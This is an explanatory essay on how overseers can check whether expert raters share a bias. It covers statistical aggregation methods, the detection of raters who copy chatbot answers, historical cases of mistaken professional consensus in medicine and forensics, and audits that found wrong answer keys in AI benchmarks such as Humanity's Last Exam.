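When 50% of the cells in the test images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancers among the target images and raised more false alarms, which brought the two kinds of error closer to balance. The slider made little difference to individuals' errors, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. Averaging nine probabilities preserves the fact that several people were unsure, which is lost in nine yes-or-no votes.

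The last step was recalibration. Using the test images, the researchers fitted a curve that turns a stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $f(p)$:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta.$$

A positive $\beta$ raises all the probabilities, and an $\alpha$ above 1 pushes them away from the middle. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2.8$, for example, 36% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 2%. Epping and colleagues fitted one curve to each person's answers, averaged the corrected answers of nine people, and then fitted another curve to the averages. The results below come from the groups for whom 20% of the test images were cancerous.

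| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | about 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person separately made the misses worse. Each person had judged only a modest number of test images, and Epping and colleagues warn that such corrections can overshoot when positives are rare. The group averages were then far too low, but consistently so. About three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous, so a single curve could move most of them to the correct side of 50%. Image classifiers the researchers trained on the labels differed in similar ways. One trained on the yes-or-no labels missed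 24% of the cancers in new images.

Recalibration needs test images with known answers, so it can't replace an answer key. If those answers come from experts, as they did in the student experiments, recalibration also moves the labels towards any error that those experts share. But an overseer without a key could still borrow the design of the experiment by splitting raters into two random groups, showing each group a different proportion of positive cases, and then having both label the same items. If one group says "yes" much more often, the mix of cases is affecting the labels, though the comparison can't show which group is nearer the truth.

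### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy without an answer key. The *Dawid–Skene model* treats each item's correct label as an unknown and gives each rater a table of error rates, such as how often they call a dangerous answer safe. A computer then fits the model by repeating two steps:

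1. Start with a guess at each item's correct label, such as the majority's choice, and use these guesses to estimate every rater's error rates.
2. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving accurate raters more weight. Return to the first step, and stop when the numbers settle.

The method can overrule a majority. If a rater who is right 90% of the time says "yes" and two who are right 60% of the time say "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are $9\times(0.4/0.6)^2=4$ to 1, assuming both answers were equally likely at the start.

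It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of rater $i$ and $A_{ij}$ for how often raters $i$ and $j$ agree. If their errors are independent once the correct label is fixed, then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, which the overseer can solve if the raters do better than chance.

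The equations that estimate accuracy from agreement rates assume that raters make errors independently. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time but share a bias that makes them agree on 90% of items. Rater 1 agrees with each of them on 58% of items. From these agreement rates, the equations give an accuracy of 59% for rater 1 and 95% for each of the other two. When raters 2 and 3 agree with each other against rater 1, the estimated probability that they are right is 99.6%, but the true probability is about 15%.

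The overseer could not tell from the model's fit whether its assumption holds. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains that yes-or-no labels from three raters contain seven independent proportions, and the model has seven numbers to adjust. The model can therefore generally match such data exactly, even when its assumption is false.

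A fourth rater allows a test, because the data then contain six more proportions than the model has adjustable numbers. With $C_{ij}=2A_{ij}-1$, independent errors in the simplified example would require $C_{12}C_{34}=C_{14}C_{23}$. If the fourth rater is right 80% of the time and doesn't share the bias, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.38, so the overseer can see that the model doesn't fit. Egami and Shin also suggest estimating the same quantity from different subsets of at least three raters and checking whether the estimates agree.

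Their version of the model allows raters to fall into groups, such as physicians from three medical traditions. Errors may be correlated in any way within a group, as long as the groups err independently of one another. The overseer needs at least three groups to estimate accuracy. If each group supplies a single yes-or-no label, the overseer needs a fourth to test whether the groups are independent. If each group contains two raters, three groups provide enough combinations of labels for a test.

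Differences in item difficulty can also violate the assumption, so Egami and Shin let accuracy vary with measured features of the item, such as text length or how much additional raters, whose labels the analysis doesn't otherwise use, disagree about it. This works only if the features capture what makes the items hard.

A panel can pass all of these tests and still share an error. Suppose four chemists all apply the same outdated rule, which gives the right answer on 80% of items, and each makes random slips 5% of the time. Because the slips are independent, the model fits perfectly and estimates that each chemist is 95% accurate, when their real accuracy is 77%. The model's "correct label" is whatever single factor best explains why the raters agree, and here that factor is the rule.

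### Agreement beyond a chatbot's answers

An overseer who suspects a chatbot caused the bias can ask it the same questions and see how much of the raters' agreement its answers explain. Zhang and colleagues built a score for this by grouping the items according to the chatbot's answer. Within each group, they compare how often a rater's answer matches another rater's answer to the same item with how often it matches the other rater's answer to a different item.

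For example, a chatbot might call 100 answers safe when a rater's colleague calls only 80 of them safe. A rater who copies the chatbot says "safe" every time and matches the colleague's label 80% of the time, whether the two labels are for the same item or different ones, so the copier scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. A rater who reads the answers might also call 80 of them safe and agree with the colleague on 90% of items. Their labels for different items would match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so this rater scores 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22.

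The method's strongest guarantee holds only if the overseer's copy of the chatbot's answers accounts for all the correlation between different cheaters' labels. In tests it didn't, because separate runs of the same model were correlated in ways that a third run didn't capture. A weaker condition did hold when the overseer used the same model as the cheaters. After accounting for the chatbot's answers, human raters agreed with each other more than copied labels agreed with human labels or with each other. This is enough to catch people who copy some or all of their answers, but not someone who first judges each item and then blends that judgment with the chatbot's.

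Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 preference pairs, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time. With four other methods, including Dawid–Skene, the figure was 65–70%, and in their worst tenth of trials it fell to 45% or lower, which is worse than guessing. The score's advantage was much smaller on toxic comments labelled by crowd workers (91% against 89% for the best alternatives), and Dawid–Skene often did better when no one was copying a chatbot.

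The method assumes that human experts have knowledge the chatbot lacks. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and as chatbots improve, honest experts will have less in common beyond the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot were always right and the experts made only independent errors, they would score zero, as cheaters do. Two physicians will also receive high scores if they share an outdated belief that the chatbot's answers don't reflect, because their agreement goes beyond those answers.

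### Raters with different training

An overseer who suspects that the raters' training gave them a shared bias can recruit people who learned the subject differently. If the suspected cause is a national guideline, physicians who trained under a different guideline might help, but physicians from another hospital in the same country won't. Both groups should label the same items without seeing each other's labels.

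Suppose pairs of physicians from the same country agree on 90% of items, while pairs from different countries agree on 78%. If each group is large, random mistakes can't explain the gap, so at least one group's judgments must lean consistently in one direction. If most of the extra disagreement concerns doses for pregnant women, the overseer knows which part of the two countries' guidelines to compare. The gap alone doesn't show which group is wrong, and both may be right, since drug laws and available brands differ between countries.

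Egami and Shin advise choosing sources of labels that err for different reasons, rather than only the most accurate ones. They suggest treating each family of language models as a separate group, and human raters as another. Separating the models by family may be optimistic, since Kohli found that models from different companies made some of the most similar errors.

Different training can also mean less knowledge. Amin and colleagues analysed estimates by members of the public of how many women or men would find a comment toxic. People made larger errors about the other group's views than about their own group's. Similarly, a veterinarian may lack a bias that all physicians share but still judge most medical answers less well than they do. A disagreement between the veterinarian and the physicians could be the first sign of the physicians' bias or an ordinary mistake by the veterinarian,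 so the overseer should recruit several outsiders and look for disagreements that recur.

### The surprisingly popular method

Sometimes a few members of a panel know that the majority is wrong. The *surprisingly popular* method tries to identify them by asking each rater for an answer and for the share of other raters they expect to give the same answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that most people will get it wrong.

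Suppose an overseer asks a large panel of pharmacists whether two drugs are safe to take together, and also asks each pharmacist to predict how the panel will vote. This method selects the answer that gets more votes than the pharmacists predicted on average.

| Answer | Actual share of votes | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

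"No" is more popular than the pharmacists expected, so the method selects it, although nearly two thirds of them voted "yes".

The reasoning comes from a model in McCoy and Prelec's (2017) *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. Suppose the pharmacists start with no opinion on whether the drugs are safe together but know how evidence spreads in their profession. If the drugs were safe, 86% of pharmacists would have seen reassuring evidence. If they weren't, 65% still would have, because the reassuring studies are old and famous. The other 35% would have seen a warning.

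By Bayes' rule, a pharmacist with reassuring evidence thinks the drugs are safe with probability 0.86/(0.86 + 0.65), or 57%, and votes "yes". A pharmacist who has seen a warning puts the probability at 29% and votes "no". The first expects 77% of colleagues to vote "yes" and the second expects 71%. If the drugs are dangerous together, 65% vote "yes" and the predictions average 75%, as in the table. If they are safe, 86% vote "yes", the predictions average 76%, and the method correctly selects "yes".

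A majority can be wrong even when all its members reason well, because reassuring evidence is common whether or not the drugs are safe. The method corrects for this by comparing the vote with what the raters expected it to be. It requires that each kind of evidence be more common when the answer it supports is true, and that raters have a fair idea of what their colleagues believe. Raters must also report their views honestly, which they may not do if the platform pays them to agree.

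The method cannot detect a shared bias when no rater has any evidence about the truth. If 65% of pharmacists would vote "yes" whether or not the drugs were safe, their predictions of the vote will also centre on 65%. Neither answer will then be surprisingly popular, and any gap between the votes and the predictions will be noise.

Unanimity is an even greater problem for an overseer who wants to check a consensus, because the method can never reject a unanimous judgment. If every expert says "yes", the share of "yes" votes is 100%, and no prediction can be higher. If nine in ten say "yes", the method will reject their answer only if the panel predicted a larger majority.

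It also needs many raters. With ten, the share of "yes" votes has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which would obscure the 10-point gap in the table. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 90 raters, but nearly all HealthBench cases had two.

Most tests have used lay people. Hosseini and colleagues had 720 Mechanical Turk workers compare countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. Combining votes with predictions recovered the correct rankings better than standard voting rules. McCoy and Prelec report that a statistical version, which also estimates each respondent's expertise, gave good results on seven datasets, including one on diagnosing skin lesions.

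### Why confidence is a poor check

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) present evidence against trusting a consensus more when the experts say they are sure. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research to read short summaries of research ideas from published articles. The experts guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each article, and stated how confident they were and how well they knew the topic.

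Individual experts chose the right tier 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time on the 89 ideas that didn't produce a tie. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well by majority vote (40.8%). None of the experts' confidence, career stage or familiarity with the topic predicted who was right.

"Right" here means only that the answer matched the journal's tier, so an editor who gave a low mark to a weak idea in a famous journal counted as wrong. The experts also had little consensus, with a kappa of 0.047. Each rated only eight ideas, so the standard error of one expert's accuracy is about 17 percentage points, which could hide a modest link between career stage and accuracy. Still, an overseer in this field who kept only the confident judgments would have had no good reason to expect better labels.

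Overseers have another reason to distrust confidence when raters share a bias. A physician who applies an outdated rule to a clear case will feel sure of the answer, and so will every colleague who learned the same rule. Confidence is more useful if the overseer can recalibrate it against known answers, as Epping and colleagues did.

### Judging AI judges by human agreement

Developers sometimes use an AI judge to check human labels or to replace some of the raters, after testing whether it agrees with people well enough. Such a test carries over the people's biases because it uses their labels as the standard. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The AI passes if the disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%, with an allowance for sampling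 error.

Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias by choosing one wrong label for each item in advance. When simulated raters made an error, they chose that label half the time and otherwise drew one at random. When the humans and the AI both had this bias, AI judges that were more accurate than the humans passed essentially every time. When only the humans had it, the more accurate judges passed 91% of the time, because they no longer repeated the humans' mistakes. Two older tests gave similar results, 90% and 91%.

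The penalty for being right can be much larger when experts agree closely. Suppose three experts have an alpha of 0.95 on yes-or-no items split evenly between the two answers, and all make the same error on 5% of them. An AI judge that is right about every item would lower alpha to about 0.90. The test allows a fall of only 0.005, so the perfect judge would fail, while a judge that made only the same mistakes as the experts would pass comfortably.

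Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the AI shares with the humans. A pass therefore does not independently confirm the human labels, especially if the AI learned from the same textbooks or from earlier labels by the same profession.

### Biases that no internal statistic can reveal

Suppose every physician on a panel recommends a treatment that does more harm than good, because every textbook and guideline they have read recommends it. If the treatment worked but they had read the same texts, they would still recommend it, with the same reasons, confidence and predictions about what their colleagues would recommend. The overseer therefore can't use any statistic calculated from these responses to determine whether the treatment works.

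Statistics can reveal a shared bias only if some raters don't have it, it weakens when the mix of cases changes, or it disappears when the answers are edited so that the longer one becomes the shorter. Even then, the overseer learns only that the labels depend on something they shouldn't, and usually needs more evidence to tell which labels are wrong. Statistics can't detect a mistaken belief that the whole profession holds and that stays the same when the panel or the task changes. If all doctors believe that a harmful treatment works, for example, someone has to check what happens to patients to discover the harm.

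## Professions that agreed and were wrong

In the late 1980s, cardiologists tested drugs they had been giving to heart attack survivors and found that the drugs were killing some of the people they were meant to protect. Paediatricians, forensic examiners and radiologists have also agreed on judgments that were wrong. In most of these cases, the consensus had lasted for decades before anyone checked it against evidence that didn't come from the experts.

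### Drugs for extra heartbeats

A heart attack can leave the heart producing extra beats. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals began treating extra beats in the late 1960s and continued for two decades without empirical evidence.

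The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared the drugs with a placebo. Patients entered the comparison only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats, as doctors wanted it to. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covered an average of ten months, during which 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

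Doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths among their own patients. At the rates in the preliminary report, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were no more common on the drugs, so they gave no warning either. Doctors did know that antiarrhythmic drugs could make a patient's arrhythmia worse. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey that 65 of 118 university cardiologists answered, 98% of respondents had seen this happen.

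The profession was also less united than it looked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers held a conference to decide whether trials had to measure deaths or could measure the suppression of extra beats instead. By Holman's account, most speakers sided with the industry, the chairman repeatedly stopped critics from opening a debate, and the regulator accepted suppression of extra beats even though some of its staff doubted that it was enough. The companies then had the same favourable studies published several times and hired sympathetic researchers to teach other doctors.

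Leefmann calls the result "manufactured certainty", but assumes that Holman's account is correct without checking it. If it is correct, one marketing campaign partly explains how many experts a doctor in 1985 would have found in favour of the drugs.

Contrary evidence had existed since 1980, when researchers in Nottingham tested a similar drug, lorcainide, on about 100 heart attack patients. Nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers put the difference down to chance and didn't publish the trial until 1993.

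CAST may have led doctors into a new error. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they then avoided flecainide in patients with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial hadn't studied.

### Laying infants on their fronts

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many paediatric textbooks and baby-care books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The usual reason was that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Hospital studies had also found that premature babies breathed better on their fronts, and doctors applied this finding to healthy babies at home.

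In 2005, the epidemiologist Ruth Gilbert and colleagues compared textbook advice on infant sleeping position with the research available when the advice was given. They found that the studies published by 1970, taken together, linked front sleeping to roughly three times the odds of sudden infant death. The studies were few and the estimate was imprecise, but it contradicted the advice. Gilbert's team estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the US and Australasia.

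Nobody ran a randomised trial. The evidence came from comparing babies who had died with babies who hadn't, and then from what happened when the advice changed. In the US, the recorded rate of sudden infant death fell by more than half between 1992 and 2001. Part of that fall may be due to coroners recording other causes of death, but deaths from choking did not rise, though the old advice implied they would.

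### Hair and bite marks in court

Doctors at least learn whether their patients survive, but a forensic examiner who tells a jury that a hair came from the defendant usually doesn't find out whether that was true. A conviction doesn't show that the examiner was right, because the testimony may have caused it.

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope. According to ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000*, no research had established how often hairs from different people look the same. Without that number, examiners could not know how strongly a resemblance pointed to the suspect, but they testified as if they did. Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes some who implied that a hair could have come from only one person and others who gave the jury a statistical probability.

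The FBI later reviewed the testimony with two defence organisations. *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports that 26 of 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in court or in laboratory reports. Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports errors in the testimony in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials in which examiners had testified against a defendant. Defendants received the death penalty in at least 35 of the 268 trials, and the testimony contained errors in 33 of those 35.

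These figures measure overstatement, not mistaken matches, since an examiner could exaggerate the strength of a correct match. DNA provides better evidence on mistaken matches. In 2002, Max Houck and Bruce Budowle reported on 80 pairs of hairs that FBI examiners had judged similar, and mitochondrial DNA showed that 9 (11%) came from different people. The true share could be higher, because mitochondrial DNA can't distinguish people with the same maternal ancestry.

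Forensic dentists agreed far more about the method of bite-mark matching than about individual cases. They had testified since the 1970s that they could match a mark on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth, and a professional board certified them to do it. When researchers showed 100 cases to 39 board-certified dentists, they first asked only whether the material was good enough to judge if the injury was a human bite. The dentists were unanimous on 4 cases, and at least 90% of them agreed on 20.

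In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded in a draft report that bite-mark analysis wasn't scientifically valid and probably never would be, according to The Intercept's *White House Report Concludes That Bite-Mark Analysis Is Junk Science* (2016). The council argued that certification, training, long experience and journal articles can't show that a method works, because none of them tests it. This argument applies to any panel of experts.

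The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents US prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic. Prosecutors had an obvious interest in keeping the evidence, but the council was also asking courts to give up methods practitioners had used for decades. Its main reason was that nobody had tested the methods properly, rather than that tests had shown them to fail.

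*Bitemark Analysis*, by Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, reviewed the method's foundations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Forensic Resources' summary, the final review found no adequate support for any of three premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can capture and interpret it. The review came nearly half a century after the first testimony.

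### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1950s studies of white British patients. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Researchers had often inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. That inference makes sense only if the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain.

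In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested that assumption by training a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported for each knee, with the radiologists' grades in a secondary role. They then tried it on 1,295 patients who weren't in the training data. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting instead for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1.

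| Gap in reported pain | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the grades leave out, which could affect treatment. If surgeons selected patients by severe pain and the network's measure of severity, 22% of Black patients' knees would be candidates for replacement, compared with 11% if they used the grade instead of the network's measure. The 22% comes from simulating this rule, and nobody has checked whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

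A network can also predict pain for the wrong reasons. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues used X-rays from the same research project to train a network to identify which clinic an image came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' backgrounds and outcomes differed between clinics, so recognising the clinic could help a network guess a patient's pain without finding anything in the knee. Pierson and colleagues had checked for this problem and found no sign that their network relied on one clinic's images. Their network might also have recognised patients' race, which would shrink the racial gap automatically. But a version trained without any Black patients, which couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain, still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times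 for versions trained on mixed groups of the same size. So race recognition can't explain the whole result, though the true share of the gap could be well below 43%.

A second team has found a similar signal. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) cropped each image to the joint, partly to remove traces of the clinic. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain, compared with 16% for Pierson and colleagues' network and 10% for the grade. Among 3,668 knees with a grade of 0, 710 were painful, and the network identified 404 of these. But at a nearby pain threshold it also flagged about 39% of all the knees without significant pain, so it would have caught many of the 710 by chance. Both teams used data from the same project, and Hill and colleagues report no test of the racial gap, so the central finding still needs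 confirmation in other patients.

The radiologists read the X-rays correctly. When two of them agree on a grade of 1, both may be right that the knee shows little of the damage the scale describes. The mistake was to treat the grade as a complete measure of what was wrong with the knee. Developers still train models on such grades. In *Deep learning in gonarthrosis classification*, three orthopaedic surgeons supplied the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

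### When outcomes can replace expert grades

As a general remedy, the knee study suggests training or testing models on what happened to people instead of on what experts thought. This works only if the measured outcome is close to what the developer cares about. The drugs in CAST reduced extra heartbeats, the outcome that earlier trials had measured, but failed on survival. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Costs are objective, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how sick Black patients were.

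The experts' own decisions can also limit which outcomes anyone observes. If surgeons operate only on knees with high grades, nobody learns how patients with low grades would have done after surgery. And many of the judgments that developers buy have no outcome to check them against. No later event shows, for example, whether a legal memo was clearly organised.

### Whether earlier checks would have caught these errors

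Even without outcome data, an overseer could have looked for contradictions, asked for reasons or compared experts with different backgrounds. In hindsight, some of those checks would have caught the errors.

| Consensus | Do the experts' judgments conflict? | Do their reasons hold up? | Would a comparison of groups help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | Little sign of it on whether a drug suppressed extra beats | No: suppressing beats had not been linked to survival | Possibly: experts with and without industry funding |
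| Front sleeping | Some textbooks differed | No: nobody had shown that babies on their backs choke more | Yes: parents in Hong Kong laid babies on their backs, and few died suddenly |
| Hair matches | Little sign of it | No: nobody knew how often different people's hairs look alike | Possibly: examiners who didn't know which hair was the suspect's |
| Bite marks | Yes, on the same cases | No: the three premises lacked support | Unnecessary, since the experts already disagreed |
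| Knee grades | Somewhat, but this wouldn't reveal what the scale omits | Partly: the grade was known to predict pain poorly | Yes: the unexplained gap between Black and white patients |

Looking for contradictions would have exposed only the bite-mark examiners. Asking for reasons works much better, and an outsider could have done it without much training. For example, a lawyer could ask a hair examiner how many other people have similar hair without knowing how to use a microscope.

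But asking for reasons would also have raised doubts about many sound practices. Doctors began giving insulin to people with type 1 diabetes in 1922 without a randomised trial, and they were right to. They saw patients recover who would otherwise have died within months. The heart drugs changed how often patients had an event that doctors already expected, so doctors learned nothing from experience. An untested reason is therefore more worrying when the experts couldn't have seen their own mistakes. Even then, it is stronger grounds for running a test than for assuming that the experts are wrong.

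### South Africa's rejection of a sound consensus

Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, doubted that HIV causes AIDS and argued that antiretroviral drugs were dangerous. In 2000 he convened an advisory panel that included many scientists who denied the link. More than 5,000 scientists and physicians responded by signing the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS clear-cut. His government still limited nevirapine, a drug that protects babies from catching HIV from their mothers, to a few pilot sites, although the manufacturer had offered it free. A court ordered wider access in 2002, and the public programme to treat adults began only in 2004.

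In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that the delays caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and left 35,000 babies with HIV. The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared South Africa with its Western Cape province, which had moved ahead with treatment, and estimated about 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The totals are close partly by coincidence, since they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, including how quickly the government could have expanded treatment. Even so, both estimates leave little doubt that the harm was enormous.

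Mbeki's kind of suspicion wasn't absurd. Critics of the consensus correctly pointed out that drug companies profited from it, and the same suspicion would have been justified about the heart drugs. Because both cases had this possible source of shared bias, we need other evidence, such as trial results, to tell them apart. In 1999, a randomised trial in Uganda had found that about 13% of babies whose mothers received nevirapine had HIV at around three months, compared with 25% of those whose mothers received a short course of an older drug. Trials of the heart drugs had shown only that they suppressed extra beats.

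The harm from being wrong differed too. A doctor who stopped prescribing encainide to a patient with no symptoms gave up a benefit that nobody had demonstrated, whereas a government that withheld antiretrovirals left people with an untreated fatal disease. If the government had doubts about safety, it could have monitored patients closely while treating them.

### How often a consensus fails

These cases don't show how often professional consensus is wrong. Historians and journalists write about them because they ended badly, and almost nobody writes about a textbook recommendation that turned out to be correct. Estimating a rate requires a list of practices chosen without regard to whether they failed.

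A *medical reversal* occurs when a new trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or doing something else. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals among more than 3,000 trials. Vinay Prasad, who worked on that review, had earlier led a survey of a decade of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* surveyed cancer journals.

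| Survey | Denominator | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general journals | Over 3,000 randomised trials | 396 | about 13% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2001–2010 | 1,344 articles about a medical practice | 146 | 11% |
| The same | 363 articles testing an established practice | 146 | 40% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 1,542 randomised trials | 64 | 4% |
| The same | 495 trials concerning established practices | 64 | 13% |

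Each survey gives a low or high failure rate depending on the denominator. Dividing by all trials understates the rate, because most trials test new treatments, which have no consensus to overturn. The 40% figure is better because it divides only by tests of established practices. In that survey, 40% of the tests contradicted the practice, 38% confirmed it, and 22% were inconclusive. People sometimes misquote the figure as though 40% of medicine were wrong.

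But researchers test the practices that somebody doubts, not a random sample. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 established practices and 100 of them are wrong. If researchers test 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the 900 right ones, and every trial gives the correct answer, 40% of the tests will be reversals although only 10% of the practices are wrong. Journals can widen the gap by preferring surprising results. Selection can also lower the share of reversals, because doctors may refuse to enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they all trust. The errors that a profession believes most firmly may therefore never be counted.

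Some reversals are themselves mistakes, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit will miss it one time in five. The cancer survey started with 68 possible reversals and looked for systematic reviews of the same practices. Reviews confirmed 20, refuted 4 and were inconclusive on 3, and the other 41 had no review. The survey dropped only the 4 refuted cases, so its total of 64 includes 44 that no review had confirmed.

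An "established practice" isn't necessarily a consensus either, since doctors can widely use a treatment they still argue about. An overseer therefore can't use these surveys to estimate what share of unanimous labels are wrong, and nobody has a comparable list for forensic science or law. The overseer can get a more useful estimate by checking a random sample of agreed labels against stronger evidence. If 10 out of 200 prove wrong, the error rate for the set they were drawn from is about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. Checking only labels that already look suspicious would repeat the bias in the reversal surveys.

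## Answer keys that experts approved and audits overturned

In physics and mathematics, an auditor can often check an expert's answer by deriving it again, without waiting for a real-world outcome. Several teams have done this with answer keys that experts wrote and other experts approved, and they found errors in a large share of the questions they reviewed. But some audits covered only questions that a strong model had failed, so they missed any errors in the other questions and reported inflated scores afterwards.

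### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions with definite answers. They submitted over 70,000 questions. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 qualified. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields scored these against a rubric, and a second round with the organisers left 2,700 for public release. The organisers then paid outsiders to report errors, removed questions that a web search could answer, and settled on 2,500 in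 April 2025.

Requiring models to fail a question before it reaches reviewers favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys. A model that answered one of these questions correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all 3,500 would go through to the reviewers. They would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions under review. An error that is rare among submissions can therefore become common in the finished benchmark unless the reviewers are good at catching it.

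In July 2025, FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the key to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were likely wrong. The following year, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented the exam in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A few weeks later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a corrected version, on which models scored substantially higher.

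### The physics regrading

The most detailed audit so far is of physics questions, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The team started with the 202 HLE physics questions that contain no images. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each question, stopping once the grader, here a language model that compares each response with the key, accepted an answer. The grader accepted an answer to 104 questions, and the reviewers examined only the other 98.

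These reviewers were physics PhD students. They saw the question, the answer key, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review. They then decided whether the question or key was faulty, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong. Ansari and colleagues ran similar audits on three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams.

| Benchmark | Rejected answers reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
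|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

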